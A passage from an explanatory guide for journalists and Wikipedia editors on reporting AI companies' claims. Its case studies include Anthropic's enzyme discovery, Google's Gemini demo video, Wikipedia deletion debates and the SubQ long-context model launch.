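It is also unclear how much human knowledge went into the search. An outsider with the full prompt and the record of every session could judge how much direction the agents received, but not what they had learned in training. Anthropic's post describes one team that does everything from training Claude in biology to running the experiments, so biologists may have influenced the search before anyone wrote the prompt. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the technical report's six authors are senior molecular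 biologists.

Some biologists objected to the word "discovery". *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, describes a widely shared post by one biologist. The biologist argued that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery comes from working out what the cluster does. A reporter can avoid taking sides by writing that Claude "identified a pattern".

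### How the headlines handled it

On launch day, Constantin (2026) wrote *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*. That headline includes the most important limitation but states Claude's role as fact. The headline by Manney (2026), *An AI Went Looking Through DNA and Found Something Humans Had Missed*, claimed more than Anthropic did and was false if Mestre is right. Anthropic had said only that Claude "appears to be the first to notice" the system's defining features.

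In China, Science and Technology Daily ran a story by Zhang Mengran (2026) under a headline that, in translation, credited AI agents with "autonomously" discovering an unknown enzyme system. The story drew on Anthropic's website, and its only outside comment was praise from the CRISPR pioneer Feng Zhang, whom Anthropic had quoted in its own post. He is a real expert and had reviewed the manuscript, but Anthropic had chosen which expert to quote.

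Smithsonian Magazine properly attributed the claim in its headline, *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026). But the article's summary stated that "the A.I. made this discovery mostly on its own". By then the Times had published Mestre's objections.

### The Gemini demonstration

Google's Gemini video of December 2023 was much easier to check. In it, a person drew pictures, moved objects around a table and talked to Gemini, which seemed to watch and answer aloud immediately. When the person silently made three hand gestures, Gemini appeared to recognize rock, paper, scissors. Google wrote in the video's description that it had reduced delays and shortened Gemini's answers.

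A day after the launch, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson reported that no such spoken conversation had taken place. Google told her it had made the video by "using still image frames from the footage, and prompting via text". TechCrunch compared the video with the actual prompts, which Google had published in a blog post for developers. Google had shown Gemini still images of all three hand gestures and typed, "What do you think I'm doing? Hint: it's a game." A Google researcher replied that the prompts and answers were real, though shortened, and that the video illustrated what people might build with Gemini.

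Both cases were about how a company obtained a result. In the Gemini case, reporters could find out by asking Google and reading its blog post carefully. The enzyme dispute is harder because the evidence that would settle it is private, some of it in Copenhagen and some at Anthropic. A reporter can only describe what each side says and what it has been willing to show.

### A procedure for reporters

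1. Name the claimant, preferably in the headline. Readers can allow for a company's interests only if they know that the claim comes from the company. It also helps to specify the person or document, since one company may make several versions of a claim. Anthropic's post said that Claude had worked "autonomously", while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely".

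2. Identify the kind of claim. A DNA pattern, a benchmark score and a training cost need different evidence. Biologists can confirm that the ART repeats exist without learning anything about how much help Claude had.

3. Ask who ran the test, on which version of the product and against what baseline. An old or weak baseline can turn an ordinary result into a record. When Meta launched Llama 4, a reporter who asked whether people could download the version ranked second on Arena would have had the real story that day. If a company does not answer, the article should mention that.

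4. Ask whether outsiders can use the product. If they can, the reporter can try it and look for results from independent testers. If they can't, nobody outside can check the performance figures yet, and readers need to know this when they see the figures.

5. Consult a specialist without a stake in the product. This is harder than it sounds. Brennen, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, found that a small number of academics dominate AI news and that many of them have ties to industry. Reporters should ask about funding and shares, and disclose any that matter. Critics can have a stake too, as Mestre does in getting credit for four years of work. A specific question, such as "Has anyone seen this pattern before?", will usually produce a more useful answer than a request for a reaction. If the specialist replies after the deadline, the reporter can add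 the reply to the online story.

6. Match the headline to the evidence. Many people read nothing else, and a qualification in the ninth paragraph does not help them. The headline should be no broader than the test, so a high score on programming problems does not justify "AI replaces programmers". A lead that is within the test's sampling error does not justify "AI beats rival".

7. Return to the story when tests appear. Search engines and other writers keep sending readers to the original article, so a correction or update belongs there as well as in any new story. A reporter can set a reminder for a month after the launch and check whether independent testers have published anything.

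### A headline and lead, rewritten

Suppose Larch, the invented company with the coding assistant, holds a launch event, and a news site publishes this:

> **Larch's new AI outperforms human programmers**
>
> Larch has unveiled a revolutionary coding assistant that outperforms professional programmers and cuts development time in half.

The reporter sends Larch three questions and learns that the comparison used 200 short problems. The assistant solved 79% of them with four tries at each. Twelve Larch engineers, with one try at each problem, averaged 71%. The claim about development time comes from a survey of 30 early customers, who estimated the saving themselves. Other customers have to join a waiting list. A better version would be:

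> **Larch says new AI beat its engineers on short coding problems**
>
> Larch introduced a coding assistant on Tuesday that it says solved 79% of 200 short programming problems, compared with an average of 71% for 12 of its engineers. The assistant had four tries at each problem and the engineers had one. Larch has not released the product to the public, and no outside test has been published.

The new lead is about three times as long, but readers now know that the assistant's advantage might disappear if both sides had the same number of tries. The customers' estimates can wait until later in the story, where there is room to explain them. The word "revolutionary" is gone because no test could support it. "Says" is better than "claims", which hints at disbelief, or "reveals", which implies that the statement is true.

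### Does attribution still spread the claim?

A critic could object that adding "Larch says" does very little to stop readers from believing a claim. People tend to find a statement more believable after seeing it several times, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect, and they may remember the number but forget its source. Someone who reads 20 news stories that attribute the 79% to Larch still sees the figure 20 times.

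This objection is largely right about attribution alone. A figure is less likely to mislead when the condition that limits it appears in the same sentence or the next one, as in the rewritten lead. If the condition will not fit, the reporter can leave out the figure. An editor can also decide that a product with no outside evidence and no customers deserves only two sentences or no coverage.

When a company claims to be first, reporters should do more than attribute the claim. "Anthropic says Claude was the first to notice the pattern" is accurate, but readers can't tell from it that other biologists might disagree. Shipman's comment suggests that reporters could have found someone who already knew about these systems by calling a few specialists on launch day.

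Ignoring company claims would be worse. Millions of people use these products and will hear about new ones anyway, often from the company. Publicity can also prompt people with relevant knowledge to come forward. The public learned of the Copenhagen work only because Anthropic's announcement had attracted so much attention.

### When doubt misleads

Some reporters respond to exaggerated claims by doubting everything, which is also a mistake. Chan's view that specific benchmark figures are usually right, and the large gains on SWE-bench Pro, suggest that a reporter who dismissed every announcement as hype would often be wrong. Readers would then be unprepared for systems that can do what their makers say.

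OpenAI's o3 shows how journalists can err by trusting a company's claims too much or too little. Doubts about its announced FrontierMath score were reasonable, since the released model did much worse. But the released model still scored roughly five times as high as other models had at the time of the announcement, though on a somewhat different set of problems, so it would have been wrong to conclude that little had changed.

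Reporters should question sceptical claims about AI in the same way as companies' claims. If a critic says that AI cannot do a certain task, a reporter should ask which model the critic tried, when, and with what tools. A failure by a free model from last year is poor evidence about the best model on sale today.

Reporters should also stop hedging once someone has confirmed a claim. After Filippo Valsorda reproduced Claude's explanation of the cryptographic seeds, "Anthropic claims to have found their origin" was no longer a fair description. Reporters could then state the origin as fact and attribute to Anthropic only what remained unchecked, such as how long Claude had taken.

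Journalists should take the same care with accusations against a company. A headline saying that Anthropic had stolen a biologist's discovery would have been a stronger accusation than Mestre himself made. The dispute also does not mean that the agents achieved nothing. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London thought there had been a real change, because an agent had taken a broad instruction and used its own judgement about what mattered in the data. He added that most of the work lies in "the gap between 'interesting pattern' and 'useful knowledge'".

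## How encyclopedias should treat company claims

Encyclopedia editors need to be stricter than reporters about which company claims they include. Readers of a news story can see its date and know that things may have changed since, but people tend to read an encyclopedia entry as a description of the present, even if nobody has edited it for a year.

Wikipedia is the most useful example because its volunteer editors write and debate their rules in public. Editors must follow Wikipedia's policies and should normally follow its guidelines. They can ignore its essays, which express only some editors' opinions.

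Wikipedia's general notability guideline covers only whether a topic should have its own article. A product that doesn't meet the guideline may still get a paragraph in the article on its maker. If a product does meet it, editors still have to decide which of the maker's claims to include.

### Whether a product gets its own article

A topic normally qualifies for a separate article if it has received "significant coverage in reliable sources that are independent of the subject". Significant coverage deals with the topic directly and in detail. Even then, editors may decide after discussion not to give the topic its own article.

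Companies and their products face a stricter guideline. Editors look for several secondary sources and treat routine reports of launches and funding rounds as trivial. The Signpost (2018), Wikipedia's own newspaper, described a call to raise the standards so that editors could remove unsuitable pages more easily. The essay *Wikipedia is not Crunchbase*, named after a database of start-ups, mocks articles that consist mainly of funding rounds. It invents a company founded by Sun Tzu and Karl Marx that first raises "$6 and a cup of tea" and then $100 million. AI companies often raise far more than $100 million, but news stories about their funding do little to show that a product is notable.

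Twenty news stories that repeat one press release don't count as 20 independent sources, because all the information comes from the company. Suppose a press release contains an error, and each reporter who checks it has an even chance of noticing. If 20 reporters check separately, the chance that they all miss it is about one in a million (0.5²⁰), but if they all copy the press release without checking, all 20 stories will contain the error.

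Editors also usually treat several pieces by the same author or organisation as one source. Carl Zimmer's story about Anthropic's enzyme search ran in both The New York Times and The Irish Times, so it counts once. It is still a strong source, because Zimmer did his own reporting.

### Three deletion debates

When Wikipedia editors disagree about whether an article should exist, they debate it publicly. The person who closes the debate is supposed to weigh the arguments rather than count votes. *WikiProject Deletion sorting/Technology*, a page that collects such debates, includes one from June 2025 about Fortude, a technology company. One editor used a table to assess whether 15 of the article's sources were independent, reliable, detailed and secondary.

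Four of the 15 sources were press releases from a distribution service, and three came from Microsoft, which had given Fortude a grant. Seven had no named author, and several of those read like press releases. One contained the phrase "as we collectively strive", which a reporter would be unlikely to write about someone else's company. Only one source had a clearly independent author, and about half of it was quotations from employees. Another editor looked up two newspaper articles and found three or four identical articles elsewhere.

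A paid writer wrote Fortude's article, disclosed the payment, and published the article on the site after reviewers had rejected it twice. Everyone who had taken a position by 28 June wanted to delete the article or redirect readers to another one. The table is only one editor's assessment, but anyone could make a similar one for an AI product, and it is much better evidence than the number of search results.

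A debate over whether to delete an encyclopedia article on inner alignment shows why. Inner alignment is the question of whether an AI system pursues the goal its developers tried to train into it. The article had relied on internet forums, Medium and LinkedIn. One editor who wanted to keep it found more than 300 results on Google Scholar. The editor who had proposed deletion then went through six papers that others had cited. One dealt with the concept directly, one used the same words for something else, three mentioned it once, and the last included it among many items in a survey. Two paragraphs of the article rested on a single sentence in one of these papers.

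Another editor rejected a paper because its lead author had worked at OpenAI, and wanted to treat it as "primary and not independent". That objection is weaker here than it would be for a paper about OpenAI's own model, where it would be a good one, because inner alignment is a general idea that doesn't belong to any company. By 28 June, five editors had voted to keep the article, five others wanted to delete it or move it to Wikipedia's draft area, and the debate was still open.

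*WikiProject Deletion sorting/Computing* has a similar debate about "LLM aided design", the use of language models to design hardware. An editor objected that nearly all the sources were arXiv preprints. The article's creator, a doctoral student, removed the preprints the same day. Someone else then found that the references, apart from preprints, came from reputable publishers such as the IEEE and the ACM. By then much of the discussion was about whether ChatGPT had written the article. This debate was also open on 28 June.

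### Products that nobody can use yet

Wikipedia's policy on predictions also covers product announcements and rumours. If editors know nothing about a product beyond its announcement, they should normally describe it in the article on its maker or on an earlier product. An AI model with a waiting list and no outside tests is a typical case. In the debate about the company Oswald Labs, an editor cited this policy against SherivanOS, a product without even an early test version.

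The same editor pointed out that some of the company's other products had disappeared from app stores. This is a poor reason to delete an article, because a notable product remains notable after it is withdrawn. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4 from its service for software developers in October 2026, but GPT-4 has had more than enough independent coverage to keep its article.

### Why a company's technical paper does not establish notability

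Editors have disagreed about company papers in other industries. Honda once sold diesel engines under the name i-CTDi. An editor reviewing the encyclopedia article about them found detailed journal papers on the engines but was unsure whether the papers were independent enough, because people at Honda had written them. The editor suggested redirecting readers to a general article on the technology unless someone could find at least two detailed sources from outside Honda.

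The papers on DEC's Alpha and Intel's Pentium 4 are also primary sources, because the people who built the chips wrote them. They are very good evidence of how the chips worked, but they don't show that anyone outside the companies found the chips important. If such papers counted towards notability, any company could earn an article by writing about itself. Wikipedia's page on single-source articles describes those that rely only on the subject's own organisation as among the "least permissible".

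Peer review does not make a company's paper an independent source. Nature's referees were independent of DeepSeek, but DeepSeek's researchers wrote the R1 paper. Wikipedia's page on independent sources distinguishes three properties that people often confuse: whether a source is self-published, independent of its subject, and primary.

| Source | Self-published? | Independent? | Primary? |
|---|---|---|---|
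| A company's announcement | Yes | No | Yes |
| DEC's Alpha paper, in DEC's own journal | Yes | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek's R1 paper, in Nature | No | No | Yes |
| A news story copied from a press release | No | No | In effect, yes |
| Artificial Analysis's test results, on its own website | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| Microprocessor Report's analysis of Alpha | No | Yes | Mostly no |

The entry for Artificial Analysis reflects a disagreement among Wikipedia editors about what "self-published" means. In January 2025 they opened a formal discussion, *Verifiability/SPS RfC* (2025), on whether to revise Wikipedia's explanation of the term. Some organisations have editors who check their staff's work, so it is unclear whether their websites are closer to a newspaper or to a personal blog.

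Wikipedia accepts self-published material from established experts whose work in the field has appeared in reliable independent publications. This matters for AI because many of the best outside tests appear only on the testers' own websites. Without the exception, editors could cite a newspaper's short summary of a test but not the test itself, which has the settings and margins of error. Citing both is better, because the test provides the numbers and the newspaper is evidence that other people thought them worth reporting.

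### Sorting a company's statements

Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires an editor who adds a statement to supply a source that directly supports it. An editor who removes "the world's fastest model" therefore doesn't have to prove that another model is faster. That would often be impossible, since the company may not have said which test it used.

Companies can be good sources about themselves. The Wikipedia essay *Avoid self-descriptions* summarises the policy that editors may cite a company for unremarkable details but not for anything "unduly self-serving". The statements in a typical AI announcement need quite different treatment.

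| Statement | Suitable source | What to write |
|---|---|---|
| Release date, licence or supported languages | The company | State it as fact |
| Price | The company for the amount, independent coverage for its importance | Give the date, or leave it out |
| A design detail | The company's technical paper | State it as fact, or attribute it if outsiders can't examine the product |
| A benchmark score | The company or an outside tester | Name the tester and give the date, model version and important settings |
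| Training cost | The company, if independent sources discuss the figure | Attribute it |
| "Fastest" or "most capable" | An independent secondary source | Name the measure and the period, or leave it out |
| A number of parameters the company has not disclosed | Strong independent reporting | Attribute it, or leave it out |

A product can have more than one release date. DEC launched Alpha in February 1992, but volume shipments began in September. OpenAI released its GPT-5.5 model to paying customers on 23 April 2026, but other users got a version of it only on 5 May. Both companies are reliable sources for these dates, but an editor should say which event a date refers to.

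Wikipedia editors normally leave out prices unless independent sources have treated them as important, because Wikipedia is not a sales catalogue. This applies even though the company is the best source for what it charges. The low price of a Chinese model might be included if newspapers discussed its effect on American competitors.

An encyclopedia entry that reports a company's benchmark score should describe the test as well as attribute the score to the company. "According to Larch, Larch 2 solves 79% of programming problems" names the source but still leaves readers with the wrong impression. An editor could instead write, "In tests that Larch published in March 2026, Larch 2 solved 79% of 200 short programming problems, with four tries at each." If an outside tester later gets 70% with one try, the editor can add that result after Larch's. Under Wikipedia's reliable sources guideline,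 editors should cover significant minority views as well as the majority view, so an entry on Google's AlphaChip should include both the company's results and its critics'.

The phrase "most capable" is unacceptable in an encyclopedia, even with "according to Larch" added. *Avoid self-descriptions* argues that a company's description of itself deserves no more weight than anyone else's description of it, and need not be included. A reporter covering a launch may have to repeat the company's slogan because it is part of the news, but an encyclopedia editor can leave it out. Wikipedia's style manual also warns against praise such as "revolutionary" and "world-class".

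Editors have less freedom than reporters to criticize an unfair comparison. Wikipedia bans original research, so they can't publish their own criticism, but they can do simple arithmetic and report plain facts from a primary source. For example, Google's technical report on Gemini gave the MMLU scores of Gemini and GPT-4 both with one answer per question and with 32, and an editor could include both pairs of scores. The editor would need a secondary source to add that Google had deliberately mixed the two methods in its announcement. If nobody has published a fairer comparison, the editor can leave out the company's comparison without citing a source.

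### Undisclosed parameter counts

OpenAI has never disclosed GPT-4's size. The news site Semafor, citing its own sources, reported that the model had 1 trillion parameters, and Wikipedia's GPT-4 entry attributes the figure to Semafor. This is defensible because Semafor did some reporting of its own. But Wikipedia's policy is to leave out rumours even when reliable outlets repeat them, so the case for including a figure would be much stronger with better evidence or several reports based on separate sources.

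The figure is more likely to mislead in a table, which usually has no room for "according to Semafor". Readers see it beside sizes that developers have published and may assume all of them are equally certain. Reporters can copy it from Wikipedia, and an editor may later cite their articles as confirmation. "Not disclosed" is a better entry, and it is also a useful fact about the company.

### The Alpha 21064 and GPT-4

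Wikipedia's entry on the Alpha 21064 gives the chip's dimensions (13.9 by 16.8 millimetres), the number of transistors (1.68 million), the size of its two internal caches (8 kilobytes each) and an account of what happens in each stage of the pipeline. Most of this comes from papers and manuals that DEC published. Readers can learn, for example, that a wrong branch prediction caused a four-cycle delay, and follow the citation to a page in the engineers' paper.

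The entry also calls the chip the highest-performing microprocessor from its introduction until 1993. The editors support this with a January 1994 article in Byte, an independent computer magazine, rather than with DEC's papers. Newer chips had overtaken the 21064 by then, so the claim covers a fixed period and will not go out of date.

But the entry states as fact that the chip predicted branches correctly about 80% of the time in most programs, citing an article by Edward McLellan, one of the chip's designers. Adding "according to DEC" to this performance claim would have been more accurate. A detailed technical paper can lead editors to trust its performance figures as much as its diagrams.

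The entry on IBM's POWER2 shows how hard it is to get superlatives right. It calls POWER2 the fastest microprocessor at its introduction in September 1993, ahead of the Alpha 21064. It also gives IBM's score of 73.3 for a 62.5 MHz version on SPEC's integer test, but DEC's 200 MHz Alpha machine had scored 106.5 on integer programs the year before. Either the POWER2 score is wrong or belongs to a slower version, or "fastest" referred to another kind of program. The entry would be clearer if it named the test behind the word "fastest".

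The corresponding entry on GPT-4 contains little about the model's design. It describes the two stages of training in general terms, lists what OpenAI withheld, and gives Sam Altman's statement that training cost more than $100 million. Much of the rest covers reactions and customers, including Duolingo, Khan Academy and the government of Iceland. These details are reasonable to include, and independent sources exist for many of them. But unlike the Alpha entry, which gives readers a fair idea of how the chip worked, the GPT-4 entry mainly tells them what people did with the model and thought of it.

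The GPT-4 entry also contains a serious attribution error. It credits the Alignment Research Center, an outside safety group, with finding that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for restricted information. That figure was OpenAI's own result, published in its GPT-4 report. Readers would conclude that an independent tester had measured the improvement. An editor could have avoided this by checking the report, which is a good reason to consult a primary source even when a newspaper article is available.

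The newer entry on GPT-5.5 handles attribution well. It reports that OpenAI gave the model a score of 82.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of working with a computer through typed commands, and listed lower scores for Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the editors' source for these scores is a VentureBeat article whose headline said that GPT-5.5 "narrowly beats" another model, Claude Mythos Preview, on the same test. Leaving out the closest rival makes GPT-5.5's lead look larger than it was. The public could not use Mythos Preview, which is a reason to omit it, but the entry could have explained that in a few words.

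The same entry includes an outside test. The UK's AI Security Institute measured an average pass rate of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 on its expert-level cybersecurity tasks and 68.6% for Mythos Preview, with standard errors of 8.0 and 8.7 points. Because the editors kept the standard errors, readers can see that the 2.8-point gap is much smaller than either one, and so is very weak evidence that GPT-5.5 was better.

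The entry on the Claude Mythos series calls it "the most complicated set of models" that Anthropic makes, without citing a source or explaining what "complicated" means. The entry on GPT-5.4 attributes the claim of a 33% reduction in factual errors to OpenAI but does not name the test. Editors could delete the statement about Claude Mythos without losing any information, and could fix the one about GPT-5.4 by looking up and adding how OpenAI counted the errors.

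### Scores that go out of date

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, GPT-5.4 four weeks later and GPT-5.5 seven weeks after that. An editor who described GPT-5.4 as OpenAI's best model would have had to correct the sentence before the end of April, and volunteers don't always make such corrections. Seven months after GPT-5.3-Codex was released, its entry still described access for software developers as "planned".

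The simplest precaution is to write sentences that will stay true. "In April 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 82.7%" will be as accurate in ten years as it is now, while "GPT-5.5 leads the benchmark" may be false within a month. Words such as "currently", "latest" and "state-of-the-art" also go out of date. When an editor needs to describe the present, Wikipedia has a standard way to mark a sentence "as of" a certain month, which helps other editors find it later.

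An accurate score can still mislead readers if the benchmark turns out to be faulty. Older entries may, for example, contain scores from SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI has since abandoned. An editor can follow SPEC's example by keeping these scores as part of the history and adding a sentence that cites OpenAI's audit.

Editors also don't need to include every score. A launch table with 20 benchmarks matters little once newer models have beaten all of them. The scores worth keeping are mostly those that independent writers still discuss months later. For example, o3's FrontierMath result led to a dispute about computing budgets and funding, and Llama 4's Arena rating led the leaderboard to change its rules. For the rest, a link to a regularly updated leaderboard is more useful than a table that nobody maintains.

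### Thin articles and uneven coverage

Strict rules can keep articles short well after a product has become important. In November 2026, seven months after the release of GPT-5.5, part of its entry still carried a notice asking for more information. In the inner alignment debate, one editor argued that AI moves faster than researchers can study it, and that Wikipedia should leave "some limited room" for articles without full sourcing. Another replied that this would break the policy on original research.

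The objection is partly right, because people look up new models in the week of the launch and may find almost nothing. But looser rules would add little reliable information. If a company has not explained how its model works, editors can lengthen the entry only with the company's own praise, rumours or their own guesses. A short entry is useful if it gives the release date, the developer, who can use the model and one properly described test result, and editors can write it on the first day.

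A more serious objection is that Wikipedia's rules favour products the press happens to cover. CNBC, The Verge and Axios all reported on GPT-5.5 on the day OpenAI released it. A small laboratory could document its model better, in an excellent technical paper, and get no coverage at all. OpenAI's model would easily qualify for an article and the laboratory's would not, even though the laboratory had given outsiders far more to check.

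The rules are probably hardest on small companies. Wikipedia's editors are not impressed by press releases, guest columns or question-and-answer interviews, according to Bulldog Reporter, a public relations trade publication. A company usually needs in-depth reporting by staff writers at outlets such as Wired or The Wall Street Journal, and companies with publicity departments are more likely to get it.

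Accepting companies' own papers as proof of notability would not make things much fairer. Large companies can write papers too, and paid writers like the one who worked on Fortude's article would soon exploit the rule. Editors would help more by making full use of specialist sources. Microprocessor Report was never a mass-market publication, but its analyses of Alpha are better evidence of the chip's importance than 20 newspaper stories based on DEC's press release. Detailed independent tests and papers by outside researchers who have used a model can provide the same kind of evidence for AI. A model with only one or two such sources can have a paragraph in an article about its developer or about a family of similar models.

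Editors should also judge each news story separately. In June 2025 the same editor proposed deleting the articles on Oswald Labs and another company, Cybage, with the same warning that Indian media "often present press releases as news". A general suspicion of one country's press makes it harder for its companies to qualify for articles, even when a reporter has done original work, though the warning may be true of many stories. The editor who assessed Fortude's 15 sources in a table took more care, and anyone who disagreed could point to a particular row.

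## A worked example: the launch of SubQ in 2026

Subquadratic, a Miami start-up with $29 million from investors, introduced a language model called SubQ on 5 May 2026. The company's chief executive announced a research result at 12 million tokens, or roughly nine million English words, in *Introducing SubQ* (Dangel, 2026). Leading models at the time could take in about one million tokens at once, a limit known as the context window.

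### Quadratic and linear growth

Most language models use a calculation called attention, which compares every token in a text with every other. Doubling the length of the text quadruples the number of comparisons, which is called quadratic growth. A text of 1,000 tokens needs about a million comparisons, one of 2,000 tokens needs about four million, and one of 12 million tokens needs about 144 trillion.

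Subquadratic says its method, Subquadratic Sparse Attention (SSA), makes only the comparisons that matter. If a model compares each token with just 100 others, it needs 100,000 comparisons for 1,000 tokens and 200,000 for 2,000. Doubling the text doubles the work, which is called linear growth. It is hard to know which comparisons to skip without making them all first, and a model that skips the wrong ones will miss information.

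Dangel called SubQ "the first LLM built on a fully subquadratic architecture". That claim was too broad, because computation in older designs such as Mamba and RWKV also grows linearly with the length of the text, as Subquadratic's own researchers later acknowledged. Those designs compress earlier text and lose details, however, so the claim worth testing was that SubQ combined linear growth with the accuracy of ordinary attention.

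### The claims on launch day

RULER and MRCR v2, two of the benchmarks in the announcement, test how well a model finds and combines facts in long texts.

| Claim | Comparison in the announcement | Tester |
|---|---|---|
| Works on texts of 12 million tokens (research model) | Other leading models, said to fail before 1 million | Subquadratic |
| Almost 1,000 times less attention computation at 12 million tokens | "Other frontier models" | Subquadratic |
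| Attention 52 times as fast | FlashAttention, a standard program for full attention | Subquadratic |
| 95.6% on RULER at 128,000 tokens | Claude Opus 4.6: 94.8% | Unnamed third party |
| 83 on MRCR v2 (research model) | GPT-5.5: 74; Claude Opus 4.7: 32.2 | Subquadratic |
| 65.9 on MRCR v2 (production model) | The same | Unnamed third party |
| 81.8% on SWE-bench Verified | Claude Opus 4.6: 80.8% | No outside tester named |

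Dangel wrote that SubQ "compares favorably" with its rivals on MRCR v2, but only the research model beat GPT-5.5. The production model scored eight points below GPT-5.5 and 17 points below the research model, and Dangel did not explain the 17-point gap.

Dangel also changed the baseline between benchmarks, comparing SubQ with Claude Opus 4.7 on MRCR v2 but with the older Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified. *Subquadratic Launches SubQ, a 12M-Token AI Model for Long-Context Tasks* (Harvey, 2026) reports that Opus 4.7 had scored 87.6% on SWE-bench Verified, so SubQ would have trailed it by almost six points. SubQ led Opus 4.6 by only five problems out of 500, well within the margin of error. OpenAI had abandoned SWE-bench Verified three months earlier.

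One number in the announcement was probably a mistake that made SubQ look worse. Dangel wrote that SSA needed "63% less compute" than FlashAttention, a reduction by a factor of 2.7. A later outside test found a factor of 62.8, so he probably meant 63 times less.

The product offered was SubQ 1M-Preview, which only selected customers could use, in a private beta. Harvey nevertheless wrote the next day that SubQ had a "native 12 million-token context window" and that access was "live today". He also gave its RULER score as 97% and its recall at 12 million tokens as 92%. The recall figure does not appear in Dangel's post.

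### Missing documents and early objections

On launch day Subquadratic also published a technical post, *How SSA Makes Long Context Practical* (2026), in which it promised a "comprehensive model card" soon. The full technical report was not ready either. *Miami startup Subquadratic claims 1,000x AI efficiency gain with SubQ model*, a news report from the launch, notes that the company had run each benchmark only once because of the cost. The company had also told reporters that a RULER test cost $8 on SubQ and about $2,600 on Claude Opus, but it had not published its prices.

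Will Depue, an AI engineer formerly at OpenAI, suspected that SubQ was an existing open-weight model with a new attention method. Alex Whedon, Subquadratic's co-founder and chief technology officer at the time, confirmed that the company had started from open-source weights. Doing so is common and does not count against the attention method, but it means that much of SubQ's general ability came from another developer's training. Depue also complained that the claims about linear growth and the speed figures "don't seem to line up".

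Others asked why such a cheap model needed a waiting list. The launch-day report mentioned Magic.dev, which had announced a 100-million-token model in August 2024 and also claimed a 1,000-fold gain in efficiency. By early 2026 there was no public evidence that anyone outside Magic.dev was using the model. That precedent justified caution but was not evidence about SubQ. Another researcher, John Rysana, thought the odds that the work was bogus were "extremely low".

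### Appen's speed test

Subquadratic asked Appen, a company that sells AI training data and testing, to check its results. Bruccoleri and Sinanan-Singh (2026) published the first results on 11 May in *Benchmarking Subquadratic’s latest model & SSA Kernel*. They timed SSA and FlashAttention-2 on the same kind of chip at four text lengths, from 128,000 tokens to one million. Over that range the text becomes eight times as long, so linear growth would multiply the time by 8 and quadratic growth by 64. SSA's time rose by a factor of 7.95 and FlashAttention-2's by 66.55. At one million tokens SSA took 0.381 seconds and FlashAttention-2 took 21.4, a 56-fold difference.

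This is good evidence for linear growth up to one million tokens, with two reservations. First, the test timed only the attention calculation, and a complete model does a lot of other work, so customers should not expect answers 56 times as fast. Second, Bruccoleri and Sinanan-Singh write that Appen had access only to Subquadratic's public-style interface and its keys. Timing a single calculation on a known chip normally requires running the code directly, and they do not explain in their summary how Appen did this.

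Appen also reported 95.6% on RULER and 81.8% on SWE-bench Verified, matching the announcement. On RULER, SubQ always found a single planted fact, but its score fell to 68% on the hardest task with several similar facts. Appen measured 86.2% on the hardest level of MRCR, which uses texts of 512,000 to one million tokens. That is 20 points above the "third-party verified" score Subquadratic had published six days earlier. With 100 test questions, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Appen may have tested a different version or used different settings.

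A few days later, Subquadratic named a second evaluator in *We're Partnering with LayerLens to Evaluate SubQ* (2026). The announcement described planned tests and added no evidence by itself.

### The June technical report

In mid-June the company published a 22-page technical report on a newer model. *SubQ-1.1-Small Technical Report*, by Ramirez, Whedon and colleagues, describes the training in some detail. They started with an open-weight model, which they do not name, that had a 262,000-token window. They replaced its attention with SSA and extended the window in stages to two million tokens, running more than a hundred experiments in the process.

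Outsiders can learn something about the method from the reported figures. At one million tokens, SSA cut the attention computation by a factor of 64.5, as if the model compared each token with about 15,500 others (1,000,000/64.5). At 12 million tokens it used 0.13% of all pairs, or about 15,600 per token. These per-token counts nearly match, as expected if the work grows linearly with input length. But using 0.13% of the pairs is a reduction by a factor of about 770, which Ramirez and colleagues call "nearly a 1,000x reduction", so the launch claim was rounded up generously.

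Ramirez and colleagues do not explain how SSA chooses those pairs, calling the mechanism "outside the scope of this report". They do explain at length why the choice matters, using a rival method from DeepSeek as their example. That method scores every pair before choosing, so the computation needed to choose grows quadratically with the length of the text. They calculate that choosing takes more computation than the attention itself once a text passes about 52,000 tokens, and 16 times as much at one million. They say SSA avoids this problem, but specialists cannot tell how. Intel's engineers, by contrast, explained the mechanisms behind the Pentium 4's speed.

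Ramirez and colleagues also stopped using MRCR to guide development. They found that versions with better MRCR scores often did worse on the company's own checks with contracts and computer code. This explanation is believable because Appen had just given SubQ 86.2% on MRCR, so the company probably wasn't dropping the benchmark to hide a poor result. However, it does not account for the three different scores in May.

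### Did anyone test 12 million tokens?

Clubic's *Une startup affirme avoir une IA plus rapide et moins chère*, published in France on 20 June 2026, reported that Appen had tested SubQ only up to two million tokens and that nobody had measured its performance at 12 million.

Appen's second set of results, published four days earlier, contradicts this. In *Putting SubQ 1.1 Small Preview to the Test on Long-Context Retrieval*, Sinanan-Singh and Rabbani (2026) hid one fact in a very long text and asked the model to return it exactly, using 50 texts at each length. The "small" models found the fact every time at 1 and 2 million tokens. At 6 and 12 million, a "nano variant" found it in 49 of 50 texts (98%).

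So Appen did test 12 million tokens, but apparently with a different model from the one it tested at two million. Ramirez and colleagues attribute the 12-million result to SubQ-1.1-Small and do not mention a nano variant. If "nano" means a smaller model, they credited the result to the wrong one, but if it means only a special set-up for long texts, the two accounts agree. Their report also contains a clear error, since one caption gives the score at 12 million tokens as 100% while the text repeatedly gives 98%.

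The result is weaker than it sounds, because a model that found the fact only 91% of the time would still get at least 49 out of 50 in about one test in 20. Finding one planted fact is also the easiest task in RULER, and it poorly predicts how well a model would compare clauses across a long contract. By late June, Appen had tested SubQ on easy tasks at 12 million tokens and on harder ones only up to one million.

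The Next Web's *A startup says it cracked the maths bottleneck holding back AI* reported on 19 June that the company "finally has the receipts". The article said that Subquadratic had asked for the tests, but it gave SubQ's score of 89.7% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench without mentioning that the model had four tries at each problem. It also quoted Depue, who now thought that the company might have built "something real and useful" but that it had not shown it had solved the quadratic problem. Only a handful of people had access to SubQ, while tens of thousands were on the waiting list.

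### The December release

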